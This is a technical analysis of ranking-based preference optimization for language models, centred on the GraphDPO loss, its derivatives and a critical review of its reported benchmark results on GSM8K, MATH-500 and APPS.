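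Three rounds can't fully order eight responses, because they leave one response with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. If the verdicts are always right and transitive, the first and last places are correct but the middle may not be, as *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes. For example, the third-best response can lose to the top two and finish with one win, behind a weaker response with two wins. Grouping responses by win count into layers of equal quality would then add false edges to the preference graph.

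Elimination tournaments focus on finding the best response. ArenaRL compares a single-elimination format, seeded by an initial ranking, with a double-elimination format, in which a response drops out after two losses and one unlucky verdict should therefore matter less. To keep the number of judgments similar, ArenaRL seeded the double-elimination format randomly. It ranked responses less accurately than the single-elimination format, so a good initial order helped more than a second chance.

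Swiss schedules have also spread to model evaluation, where the ranking is the final product. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models on therapeutic skill, reports that four Swiss rounds agreed closely with a full all-pairs ranking at about half the cost. *HumorRank* (2026) uses only two or three rounds per model for each prompt, then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. It can combine results across prompts because the same models answer all of them. A preference graph for training compares responses to a single prompt, so it can't combine results this way, and a sparse schedule may leave each response with very few verdicts.

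*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tests collecting human feedback on random pairs first and then switching to Swiss pairing. The developer can prepare the random pairs in advance, which reduces the computation needed while people are labeling. Swiss pairs depend on earlier results, so labelers have to wait for each round to finish. Shah and colleagues assume a list of pairs fixed in advance, so their error rates don't carry over directly to tournaments.

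### Responses that share a beginning

Qiu and colleagues change how the responses are written rather than choosing pairs more carefully. In ordinary data, which they call *chain-based* (the term doesn't refer to a chain of comparisons), the model writes each response independently. For *tree-based* data, the model writes a response, then goes back to points along it and writes different continuations. The finished responses are the leaves of a tree, and many share a beginning. In both kinds of data, the pairs to compare are chosen at random.

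Their theory treats all possible responses as nodes in a network. Each human judgment links two responses, and the inductive bias edges add links between similar ones. To infer how two uncompared responses differ in reward, one follows a path of links between them and adds up the variances. The *mean inference distance*, which should be small, is the variance along the best path, averaged over random pairs of responses.

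The theorem describes how this distance shrinks as the number of preference pairs $n$ grows. The result that favors trees concerns diverse tasks with limited data. Qiu and colleagues divide the responses into $M$ clusters of similar ones and call a task diverse if the average distance within a cluster falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Data are limited if the uncertainty within clusters remains substantial. Up to constant factors, the bounds are then

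$$\text{chain-based: } \frac{I(\log n)^{1+\alpha}}{n^{\alpha}\log\log n},\qquad \text{tree-based: } \frac{I(\log n)^{2\alpha}}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $I$ is the average distance before any judgments. The tree-based bound is smaller by a factor of $(\log n)^{1-\alpha}/\log\log n$, which grows without limit, though very slowly. When data are so plentiful that the uncertainty within clusters approaches zero, the chain-based bound is the smaller one. For the other types of task in the theorem, the two are equivalent.

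Several assumptions lie behind this result:

- The uncertainty on each link follows a logistic distribution, as the Bradley–Terry model suggests.
- Only the best path between two responses matters, and the steps along it are independent.
- The possible responses vastly outnumber the judgments, and similarity alone says little about two random responses.
- Responses on the same large branch of the tree are very similar, and those on different branches are entirely unrelated.
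- A trained reward model draws inferences from the network about as well as possible.

Qiu and colleagues describe the simplified treatment of paths and branches as an approximation. A more basic limitation is that the theorem gives only upper bounds for both kinds of data, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. It's also hard to conclude much from the formulas at realistic dataset sizes. With 20,000 pairs and the unknown constants left out, the factor in favor of trees is 1.4 for $\alpha=0.5$, but 0.55 for $\alpha=0.9$, which would favor ordinary data.

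The experiments are more direct evidence. Qiu and colleagues built a chain-based and a tree-based dataset for each of three tasks. Each dataset had about 20,000 preference pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used that reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to new prompts.

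| Task | Chain-based beats starting model | Tree-based beats starting model | Tree-based beats chain-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| Mathematics (GSM-8K) | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

In another test, the conversation model wrote between 4 and 512 responses per prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Qiu and colleagues trained the language model on those picks. Results kept improving as the number of responses grew when the reward model was tree-based, but hardly changed when it was chain-based. Choosing among hundreds of responses requires fine distinctions, which the tree-based reward model may have learned to make by comparing responses with a common beginning.

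However, the labeling also differed. For tree-based pairs, the researchers added the shared beginning to the prompt so that GPT-4 would focus on the part where the responses differed. Some of the gain may come from these more focused judgments rather than from the structure of the data. GPT-4 also judged the final answers as well as labeling the training pairs, which would have favored a reward model that had learned GPT-4's particular preferences.

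## Training on the whole graph: from ranked lists to GraphDPO

Once a developer has ordered several responses, a loss uses that order to raise some scores and lower others during training. Losses differ in how they weight the comparisons and how they treat ties. The eight APPS programs from earlier are a good test case. Two passed all their tests, three passed 60% and three passed none, which gives three layers, 21 edges and seven tied pairs.

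### Pairs from a ranked list

The simplest method keeps only the best and worst responses and trains on that pair with DPO. Liu and colleagues used this method as a baseline. When programs tie, the developer has to pick one of the two perfect programs and one of the three failures. This creates no false comparison, but it leaves the other six programs unused.

Training on neighboring pairs, which Gwon and colleagues considered, works badly when there are many ties. Sorting the eight programs gives seven neighboring pairs, but only two of them contain programs from different layers. The other five are ties, and DPO would treat whichever program came first in the list as the better one.

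The all-pairs loss applies DPO to every edge of the graph:

$$\sum_{i\to j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the log-ratio score of response $i$. A tied pair has no edge, so it adds nothing to the sum. Any more elaborate method has to beat this one, which already uses all 21 comparisons and no false ones.

### PRO and the problem of a strict order

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed PRO, which trains on a full ranking with the Plackett–Luce formula. PRO scores each response by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), without a reference model. It also adds ordinary training on the top response to keep the text fluent. The weight of this added training grows with the length of the ranking, from 0.05 for two responses to 0.2 for three.

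The formula requires a strict order, so a developer with tied responses has to make one up. The effect is easiest to see with log-ratio scores, which are all zero at the start of training because the model is identical to its reference copy. From there, training will first raise the scores for which the derivative of the loss is negative and lower those for which it is positive.

For the three programs that failed every test, the Plackett–Luce derivatives are 0.22, 0.72 and 1.72, so training pushes one failure down almost eight times as hard as another, although the verifier gave them the same score. These differences would average out if the developer shuffled the ties many times, but with a single arbitrary order they remain as noise.

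Song and colleagues noticed a related problem: the formula treats a response slightly worse than the winner the same way as one far worse. To fix this, they multiply each losing response's score in the formula by the gap between its reward and the winner's, as scored by a reward model. The pressure on a losing response weakens as the gap shrinks and disappears as the gap approaches zero, although an exact tie causes a division by zero in the formula's temperature. They report that this weighting helped considerably when they left out the extra training on the top response, and a little when they kept it.

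### LiPO: pairs with unequal weights

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed from research on search engines, where the task is to rank documents for a query. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is the all-pairs loss with a weight on each pair:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(i))}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(j))}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is response $i$'s quality label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau(i)$ is its position when the responses are sorted by the model's current scores. The first factor gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality. It is 0.98 when the best and worst responses have labels of 0.99 and 0.01, but only 0.02 when their labels are 0.51 and 0.49. Ordinary DPO and Plackett–Luce treat these two cases alike. GraphDPO does too, because the two cases produce the same edge.

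The second factor gives more weight to pairs near the top of the model's own ranking. For the same labels, a pair in first and second place counts about 21 times as much as a pair in seventh and eighth place. At the start of training, when all the scores are zero, the ranking and the weights are both arbitrary.

Liu and colleagues describe both PRO and LiPO as assuming a strict ranking. That is true of PRO, but LiPO sums only over pairs with different labels, so a tied pair adds nothing, just as in GraphDPO. Ties have only an indirect effect, because two tied responses still have different positions in the model's ranking and so get different weights.

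The LiPO experiments also give a reason to doubt that a full ranking is automatically better than pairs. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt and trained a model with 770 million parameters on them. A larger language model then compared its outputs with reference answers. The outputs won as follows:

| Loss | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 44.8% |
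| Plackett–Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Plackett–Luce did no better than equally weighted pairs. Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ, choosing its summary as the best of three in 40% of cases, compared with 19% for all pairs and 16% for Plackett–Luce. Liu, Qin and colleagues attribute Plackett–Luce's weaker results to the fact that it ignores the size of the labels. Exact ties can't explain much of the difference, because each label was an average of win probabilities from a reward model, and such averages are rarely equal.

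### Sets, target shares and group averages

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend Bradley–Terry from two responses to two sets, one chosen and one rejected. Their method is called MPO. SWEPO, a related method from largely the same researchers, also uses weighted groups. The simplest loss for two sets, without any weights, is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{chosen}}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{all}}e^{s_i}}.$$

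Ties within a set cause no trouble, but training also ignores real differences within a set. The average pass rate of the eight programs is 0.475. If the developer divides them at that average, the perfect programs and the 60% programs both go into the chosen set and are never compared with each other. MPO reduces this loss of information by giving more weight to responses whose reward is far from the average. A perfect program, 0.525 above the average, therefore gets more weight than a 60% program, which is only 0.125 above it.

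Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment*, turn the rewards into target shares that add up to one. Each response's share is proportional to $e$ raised to its reward, and training moves the model's own shares, computed from the log-ratio scores, towards these targets. With pass rates as rewards, the targets are 0.196 for each perfect program, 0.131 for each 60% program and 0.072 for each failure. Equal rewards get equal shares, so this loss uses ties by drawing the tied scores together. It also has a finite optimum, where the gaps between scores equal the gaps between rewards. But when Liu, Qin and colleagues tested a similar loss, with targets proportional to the labels, it won only 58.6% of the comparisons on Reddit summaries.

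GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that needs no pairs. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Of the eight programs, those in the top layer each get 1.32, those in the middle layer 0.31, and those in the bottom layer −1.19, so tied programs get the same value.

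GRPO uses the size of the score gaps, which a preference graph discards. If the middle programs had passed only 10% of their tests, their value would have been −0.45, and GRPO would have made them less likely. GraphDPO's effect on them would have stayed the same.

### The GraphDPO loss

GraphDPO gives each response its own small contest against the responses it beats, its dominated set $\mathcal N^-(i)$. The loss for response $i$ is

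$$\ell_i=-s_i+\log\Big(e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N^-(i)}e^{s_j}\Big).$$

This is the negative log of the Plackett–Luce probability of picking response $i$ first from a group containing it and its dominated set. The loss falls when the response's score rises or when the scores of the responses it beats fall. Responses in the same layer are never in each other's dominated sets, so no term compares them.

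A response that beats nothing has no contest of its own. The loss for the prompt is the average over the others:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{graph}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,\mathcal N^-(i)\neq\varnothing}\ell_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of responses with a nonempty dominated set. Before computing the loss, Liu and colleagues subtract the prompt's average score from every score. This helps with numerical accuracy and changes nothing else, because only differences between scores matter.

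With two responses and one edge, the only contest is between the winner and the loser. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(s_1-s_2)$, which is exactly DPO.

When all eight programs have a score of zero, a perfect program is compared with the six programs below it, so its loss is log 7, or 1.95. A 60% program is compared with the three failures, so its loss is log 4, or 1.39. The average loss over the two perfect programs and three 60% programs is 1.61. The failures have no losses of their own, but each one is included in the losses of all five programs above it.

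Averaging over responses also changes how much a whole prompt counts. Suppose a verifier marks eight answers only as right or wrong. If one answer is right, the derivative for its score is −0.875 at the start of training. If seven are right, their derivatives add up to −0.5. Averaging the all-pairs loss over its edges would give −0.5 in both cases. GraphDPO therefore puts more emphasis on prompts where right answers are rare, which seems sensible because the model has the most to learn from them. The published code leaves prompts without any edges out of the batch average, so they don't reduce the weight of the others.

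When a verifier marks answers only as right or wrong, GraphDPO resembles a contrast between two sets, but it is stricter because it compares each correct answer with the wrong ones separately. Suppose two correct answers have scores of 2 and 0, and one wrong answer has a score of 0. The simple two-set loss is already low, at 0.11, because the first correct answer gives the chosen set a large total. Its derivative with respect to the second correct answer's score is only −0.01, so training barely raises that score. In GraphDPO, the second correct answer has only a one-half probability of winning its own comparison with the wrong answer, and the derivative before averaging is −0.5. Liu and colleagues credit these separate comparisons for GraphDPO's advantage over MPO and SWEPO on mathematics, where the graphs have only two layers.

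### Computing the loss in three passes

Computing each contest separately would mean adding up many of the same numbers again and again. In a layered graph, all responses in one layer have the same dominated set, so Liu and colleagues can reuse the sums:

1. Add up $e^{s}$ within each layer. For the eight programs at zero, the sums are 2, 3 and 3.
2. Starting from the bottom layer, add these sums together. The total below the middle layer is 3, and the total below the top layer is 6.
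3. For each response, add its own $e^{s}$ to the total below its layer, take the log and subtract its score. This gives log(1 + 6) for each perfect program and log(1 + 3) for each 60% program.

Once the responses are sorted into layers, the number of steps grows in proportion to $K$, the number of responses. This shortcut doesn't work for a general acyclic graph, because the dominated sets of two responses may overlap only partly. The number of steps then grows with the number of edges, which is at most $K(K-1)/2$.

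Liu and colleagues present linear running time as one of the method's main contributions, but it makes little difference at the sizes they tested. They ran a simpler version that loops over pairs, since even that takes negligible computation compared with processing the responses with a language model. GraphDPO adds more computation by requiring the log-probabilities of all eight responses, whereas DPO on the best and worst needs only two.

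### A verified solution and a KL penalty

When the model fails a problem on every attempt, the dataset may still contain a correct solution. GraphDPO can add this solution as an extra response, which Liu and colleagues call ground-truth anchoring. The solution has an edge to every response that scores lower, and its loss has the same form as the other responses' losses. If all eight programs failed, adding the solution would create eight edges and make the problem usable for training. It would not help if all eight were perfect, because no program would score lower than the solution.

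The solution's loss starts with a weight between $K/4$ and $K/3$, or about 2 to 2.7 for eight responses, which falls to 1 during training. Liu and colleagues want the solution to guide training early, when the model writes few good responses, and to matter less as the model improves.

Liu and colleagues' formula and code give this steering different strengths. The formula adds the weighted loss to the average over the model's own responses, so for the eight programs and a weight of 2, the upward pressure on the verified solution is ten times that on each perfect program. The code instead includes the solution in a weighted average with the other responses, which makes the ratio two. By the end of training, when the weight is 1, the ratio is five in the formula and one in the code. The code probably reflects what they intended, since they say the final weight should put the solution on equal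 terms with the other responses.

The full training loss has one more part:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{graph}}+\lambda_{\text{gt}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The KL term is a second use of the reference model, which already appears in the log-ratio score. The term is the log of each token's probability under the model in training minus the log of its probability under the reference model, averaged over the tokens in each sampled response and then over the responses. Its weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ rises at the start of training and later decays to zero.

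The value of this term estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model, but minimizing it may not keep the model close. If training treats the sampled responses as fixed when it computes derivatives, the term lowers their log-probability regardless of the reference model. Because a model's probabilities must add up to one, pushing down every response in proportion to how often it occurs has no effect on average. Averaging over tokens changes this only by slightly favoring longer responses.

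### The same constraints with different weights

The derivatives at the start of training show how GraphDPO differs from simpler losses. The values below are for summed losses, before averaging. For Plackett–Luce, the order within each layer is arbitrary.

| Loss | Perfect programs | 60% programs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | −0.857 each | −0.464 each | +1.036 each |
| All pairs | −3 each | −0.5 each | +2.5 each |
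| Plackett–Luce | −0.88, −0.73 | −0.57, −0.37, −0.12 | +0.22, +0.72, +1.72 |

In the all-pairs loss, each win adds −0.5 and each defeat adds +0.5. A perfect program gets −3 from its six wins. A 60% program gets −1.5 from three wins and +1 from two defeats, for a total of −0.5. A failing program gets +2.5 from five defeats.

In GraphDPO, a program's own contest can never lower its derivative by more than 1, however many responses it beats. A perfect program wins its contest with a probability of 1/7, so its derivative is −(1 − 1/7), or −0.857. A 60% program gets −0.75 from its own contest and 1/7 from each of the two contests it loses, for a total of −0.464. A failure gets 1/7 from each perfect program's contest and 1/4 from each 60% program's contest, for a total of 1.036.

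The proportions between these numbers matter more than their overall size, which a developer can offset by changing the learning rate. In the all-pairs loss, 80% of the upward pressure goes to the two perfect programs. In GraphDPO, they get 55% and the three 60% programs get the remaining 45%, so partly correct programs receive a much larger share.

Both losses nevertheless contain the same 21 constraints. Each approaches zero only when every program scores far above every program it beats, and neither ranks tied programs against each other. If GraphDPO trains better models than the all-pairs loss, the improvement must come from the weighting rather than from extra information in the graph. The most direct test would be to train on the same 21 edges with each loss, because comparing GraphDPO with DPO on a single pair changes the number of responses as well as the weighting.

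### How close the loss is to a ranking probability

When the graph is a strict ranking, the GraphDPO contests are the successive choices in the Plackett–Luce model. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two losses are 0.41 and 0.31. They add up to 0.72, which is the negative log of 0.486, the probability of the full ranking. GraphDPO averages the losses instead of adding them, but for a given number of responses this only changes the scale of the loss.

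The match fails when there is a tie. Suppose A and B each beat C and are tied with each other, and all three scores are equal. GraphDPO multiplies the probability that A beats C by the probability that B beats C. Each is 1/2, so the product is 1/4. In the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that C comes last is 1/3. The results differ because GraphDPO treats the contests as independent, while in a Plackett–Luce ranking C's loss to A makes a loss to B more likely.

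Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is in general only a *surrogate*, a convenient stand-in for a likelihood. They say it matches a grouped version of Plackett–Luce on layered graphs if the elimination steps are independent. The example with C shows that ordinary Plackett–Luce does not meet this condition even in a graph with two edges.

A surrogate can still train a model well, and many successful losses are not likelihoods. For some ranking losses, statisticians can prove that enough data will lead to the right ranking even when individual comparisons are noisy. Liu and colleagues do not claim such a guarantee for GraphDPO on general graphs.

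### Zero loss needs unlimited gaps

Liu and colleagues do prove that a small loss implies correctly ordered scores. If a response's loss is at most $\varepsilon$, its score exceeds that of every response in its dominated set by at least

$$-\log\big(e^{\varepsilon}-1\big).$$

For a loss of 0.1, this gap is 2.25, and for a loss of 0.01 it is 4.6. Any response whose own loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, scores higher than every response it is preferred to. An average loss below 0.69 doesn't guarantee this for each response, because several small losses can offset a large one.

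As the loss approaches zero, the required gap grows without limit. This agrees with Ford's condition, under which an acyclic graph has no finite best scores. The KL term can't prevent this growth, since its weight decays to zero by the end of training. In practice, the gaps stay finite because training stops and because the model keeps writing new responses, so it doesn't train indefinitely on a single graph.

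### Which responses get the most pressure

Liu and colleagues claim that responses ranked below many others in the graph get more downward pressure, but also that responses that already have low scores get exponentially less. These claims seem to conflict because the worst responses usually have low scores and rank below many others.

Both claims follow from the derivative. For a response $j$ with a contest of its own, the summed loss gives

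$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}\sum_i\ell_i=\underbrace{\sum_{i:\,j\in\mathcal N^-(i)}p_i(j)}_{\text{contests it should lose}}-\underbrace{\big(1-p_j(j)\big)}_{\text{its own contest}},$$

where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of picking $j$ in the contest of response $i$. For a response that beats nothing, the second part is absent.

Liu and colleagues' proof that pressure grows with the number of superiors includes only the first part of the derivative, which is the whole derivative only for responses at the bottom of the graph. For a 60% program, the first part alone is +0.286, which would mean that training lowers its score. Including the program's own contest changes the derivative to −0.464, so training raises the score.

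For the failures, the number of superiors determines the number of terms in the sum, and the current scores determine the size of each term. At the start, all scores are equal, so the number of terms matters most. The sizes still vary a little because a perfect program spreads its pressure over six responses and a 60% program over only three. As a result, the 60% programs supply 72% of the pressure on the failures.

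As training separates the responses, their scores increasingly determine the derivatives. Suppose the perfect programs have reached a score of 2 and the 60% programs 1, while two of the failures have dropped to −2 and the third has risen to 1. All three failures still have five superiors, and each started with a derivative of 1.036. The derivative is now 0.09 for the two low-scoring failures and 1.72 for the high-scoring one. The ratio between these is $e^3$, or about 20, because the scores differ by 3.

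So training first lowers the scores of clear failures, then those of bad responses that the model still rates highly. Liu and colleagues compare this to a curriculum that puts easy lessons before hard ones. The all-pairs loss behaves similarly, since DPO also gives less weight to a pair that the model already orders correctly. With the same scores, its derivatives would be 0.18 for the low-scoring failures and 2.04 for the high-scoring bad response. The shift is sharper in GraphDPO because the losers in a contest share a fixed amount of probability, and one high-scoring loser gets most of it.

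Liu and colleagues also say this weighting makes training robust to noise, because low-scoring or noisy responses get little weight. But nothing in the loss identifies which labels are wrong. If the high-scoring "failure" is a correct program whose test run crashed, its high score is deserved, yet the loss pushes it down 20 times as hard as the real failures. The weighting protects against errors in responses that already have low scores, where errors do less harm anyway.

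How quickly the scores come to determine the weights depends on $\beta$ in the log-ratio score. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for APPS, 0.05 for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.002 for the harder problems of MATH. To create a score gap of 1 between two responses, training has to change the difference in their log-probabilities by 2 on APPS, 20 on GSM8K and 500 on MATH. On MATH, the scores probably stay close together for much of training, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. The shift towards high-scoring mistakes is therefore likely to matter much more for APPS than for MATH.

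### Transitivity has to come from the graph

Liu and colleagues write that GraphDPO enforces transitivity. In one sense, any method that gives each response a single score does this, because ranking by score is always transitive.

Suppose a judge preferred A to B and B to C but never compared A with C. GraphDPO then has one contest between A and B and one between B and C, just like DPO on two pairs. At the start, the derivatives for A, B and C are −0.5, 0 and +0.5. If the developer adds the inferred edge from A to C, they become −0.67, −0.17 and +0.83. The extra edge doesn't change which orders satisfy the graph, but it pushes C down harder and also pushes B up.

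The loss can't add this edge. It preserves transitivity when the developer supplies a transitive graph, which verifier scores always produce. With a judge's separate verdicts, the developer has to fill in the missing edges and check for cycles before training. If the judge had preferred C to A, the loss would include a third contest that contradicts the other two.

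## What the GraphDPO experiments show

GraphDPO trains on the same constraints as an all-pairs loss but weights them differently, so it is worth using only if it produces better models. Liu and colleagues tested it on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. It came first on all three, but the experiments show less clearly why.

### Models and problems

All the models have 4 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen3 family. For mathematics, Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. For programming, they started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general assistant. In the main experiments, the model wrote eight responses per prompt.

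| Benchmark | Training problems | Test problems | What the verifier checks | Longest response in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,473 | 1,319 | Final answer right or wrong | 1,024 tokens |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,000 | 500, called MATH-500 | Final answer right or wrong | 2,000 tokens |
| APPS (programming) | 1,644 | 1,000 | Share of hidden tests passed | 7,000 tokens |

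Liu and colleagues kept only the APPS problems in which a program reads an input and prints an output. They also deleted the worked examples from the problem descriptions, because these were identical to the hidden tests and a model could have passed by copying the expected outputs. These changes make the comparison between methods more trustworthy, but the APPS scores can't be compared with those in other papers.

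### Results with and without the added solution

Each GraphDPO result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. The latest version of the paper also averages the preference-based baselines over several runs, while an earlier version reported one run of each. The table shows Liu and colleagues' single runs for the individual baselines, rounded to one decimal place, followed by the best baseline average from the latest version. SPIN repeatedly trains a model on pairs that include its own earlier responses.

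| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 84.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| GRPO | 85.4% | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| SPIN | 87.5% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| PRO | 88.7% | 83.6% | 68.6% |
| LiPO | 89.2% | 85.6% | 69.3% |
| MPO | 90.2% | 84.2% | 68.2% |
| SWEPO | 91.2% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| **Best baseline, averaged over runs** | 91.29% | 85.40% | 68.96% |
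| **GraphDPO** | 92.42% ± 0.33 | 87.40% ± 0.20 | 72.93% ± 0.72 |
| **GraphDPO with added solution** | 92.75% ± 0.09 | 88.87% ± 0.61 | 73.76% ± 0.19 |

The comparison with the baselines is fairer when GraphDPO is trained without the added solution, since a verified solution is extra training data. Trained this way, it leads the best baseline by 1.13 points on GSM8K, 2.00 on MATH-500 and 3.97 on APPS. Some of the margins that Liu and colleagues quote are larger, including 3.47 points on MATH-500 and 4.80 on APPS, because they use the anchored version, which includes the solution. They also use that version when they state that the GSM8K lead over SWEPO is about 14 times the variation between runs. Without the added solution, the lead is about 3.4 times GraphDPO's own standard deviation, which is still a clear difference.

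The error bars cover the variation between training runs but not the effect of which problems are in the test set. The GSM8K lead amounts to about 15 problems out of 1,319, and the MATH-500 lead to 10 out of 500. A model that solves 87% of problems like those in MATH-500 would typically score about 1.5 points higher or lower on a different set of 500. The uncertainty in the lead is probably smaller than this, because both methods are tested on the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, a two-point lead on MATH-500 isn't enough on its own to establish which method is better.

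GraphDPO's consistency across benchmarks is stronger evidence. It beats every baseline on all of them, with two different starting models, while the baselines' ranking changes considerably between benchmarks. SWEPO, for example, is the best baseline on GSM8K but falls behind GRPO, PRO, MPO and LiPO on APPS. However, Liu and colleagues used a different $\beta$ for each benchmark. All methods shared an optimizer and a learning-rate schedule, but the baselines' own settings may not have suited each benchmark equally well.

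### How much comes from ignoring ties

Liu and colleagues describe PRO as GraphDPO without the graph edges and the added solution, so they attribute the gap between the two methods to the graph. To check whether the number of responses alone explains the gap, they trained models with both methods on GSM8K, using two, four and eight responses per prompt.

| Responses per prompt | PRO | GraphDPO | Gap |
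|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7% | 88.78% | 2.08 |
| 4 | 88.3% | 92.04% | 3.74 |
| 8 | 88.7% | 92.42% | 3.72 |

PRO with eight responses does no better than GraphDPO with two, so the number of responses can't explain the gap. The figures in this experiment are labelled as coming from a single seed each, but that is doubtful because GraphDPO's 92.42% is identical to its average over three seeds in the main results.

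The first row is the most informative. With two responses, a graph has at most one edge. If one response is right and the other wrong, GraphDPO's loss and PRO's Plackett–Luce loss both equal the DPO loss, provided both use log-ratio scores. The methods differ only when both responses are right or both are wrong. GraphDPO then skips the prompt, while PRO has to put the responses in some order and train on that order.

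Such ties are very common on GSM8K. If the untrained model had the same 81% chance of solving every problem, two answers would get the same verdict 69% of the time. The real share must be higher because some problems are easier than others, and it rises further as the model improves. Most of PRO's training pairs at this size would therefore be arbitrary. These pairs probably explain the 2.08-point gap, which is more than half of the gap at eight responses, but with only one seed, the gap could also be due to luck.

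Avoiding false comparisons is useful, but it doesn't require a preference graph. A developer using ordinary DPO can drop tied pairs, as OpenAI did when training InstructGPT's reward model.

SWEPO and MPO are a better test of what GraphDPO adds, since they compare a chosen set with a rejected set and never rank responses within a set. On GSM8K, SWEPO leads PRO by 2.47 points, averaged over runs, and GraphDPO adds the remaining 1.13 points of its own lead over PRO. Ignoring ties can't explain those 1.13 points. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the separate contest that GraphDPO gives each correct answer, which is plausible, but no experiment changes only that feature.

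The experiments lack a comparison with DPO trained on every edge of the same graph. SPIN, the pairwise method in the table, trains on one chosen and one rejected response at a time, so it leaves out most of the comparisons that GraphDPO uses. LiPO is the closest substitute, because its original loss compares all pairs except ties and gives some pairs more weight. GraphDPO beats the single LiPO runs by 3.2 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on MATH-500 and 3.6 on APPS. These gains would be good evidence for GraphDPO's weighting if the LiPO baseline skipped ties. But Liu and colleagues describe LiPO as a method for strict rankings, so their version may have ordered tied responses arbitrarily.

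### More responses and an added solution

A second set of GSM8K experiments varied the number of responses with and without the verified solution.

| Responses per prompt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without added solution | 88.78% | 92.04% | 92.13% | 92.42% |
| With added solution | 91.81% | 92.12% | 92.65% | 92.75% |

Most of the improvement from left to right may come simply from having more usable prompts, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to a richer graph. A GSM8K prompt contributes to training only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. If the model had the same 81% success rate on every problem, this would happen for 31% of prompts with two responses, 57% with four and 81% with eight. The real shares are lower because problems differ in difficulty, but they rise in the same way. More responses also provide more comparisons within each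 usable prompt, but the model has to write and process every response. Going from four to eight doubles that work for a gain of 0.38 points.

The added solution raises accuracy by 3.03 points with two responses and by 0.33 with eight. This fits the same explanation, because the solution supplies edges that the prompt would otherwise lack when both responses are wrong. With eight responses, this is needed less often, but the solution still adds 1.47 points on MATH-500 and 0.83 on APPS, which are harder benchmarks.

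Liu and colleagues also gave the verified solution to PRO, and PRO's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.3%, so the solution alone doesn't explain GraphDPO's lead. GraphDPO's accuracy changed by less than 0.2% between initial solution weights of 2.0 and 2.5.

### Does the depth of the graph matter?

The graph's depth can't explain the gains on either mathematics benchmark, because marking answers right or wrong allows only two layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, yet their discussion of MATH-500 credits the graph with letting "multiple partially correct solutions" coexist. Their verifier gives no partial credit on that benchmark, so an answer with one arithmetic slip is in the same layer as one that is nonsense from the first line.

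Only APPS can have deeper graphs. To see whether depth helps there, Liu and colleagues had the untrained model write eight programs for each of 400 test problems, counted the layers, and measured how much GraphDPO training improved the pass rate.

| Layers in the untrained model's programs | Problems | Gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 329 | 16.8 points |
| 3 | 58 | 25.9 points |
| 4 or more | 13 | 36.2 points |

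They conclude that the improvement comes from the multi-layer structure. The table doesn't support this conclusion, for several reasons.

These are test problems, so the model never trained on their graphs. Depth here describes the problem and the untrained model's attempts at it. If those attempts have three or four different pass rates, the model can partly solve the problem and has room to improve. Any method that made the model better at programming might gain most on such problems. The table compares GraphDPO only with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the baselines follow the same pattern.

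The first row also seems to mix two kinds of problem. If the accompanying text is right that only 47% of the 400 problems have two or more layers, then just 117 of the row's 329 problems have exactly two. In the other 212, all eight programs passed the same share of tests. If those programs were all perfect, no training could improve the result. Including such problems would lower the row's average and make the gains at greater depth look more impressive.

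The overall gain is also puzzlingly smaller than in the main results. The three rows average 18.75 points, weighted by the number of problems, whereas GraphDPO improves on the untrained model by 28.7 points in the main test. That test has 1,000 problems and this one has 400, but a random selection of 400 would rarely be off by ten points.

The deepest group also has only 13 problems. If gains on individual problems have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is a guess, the group's average has a standard error of about 11 points, so the difference between 25.9 and 36.2 could easily be chance.

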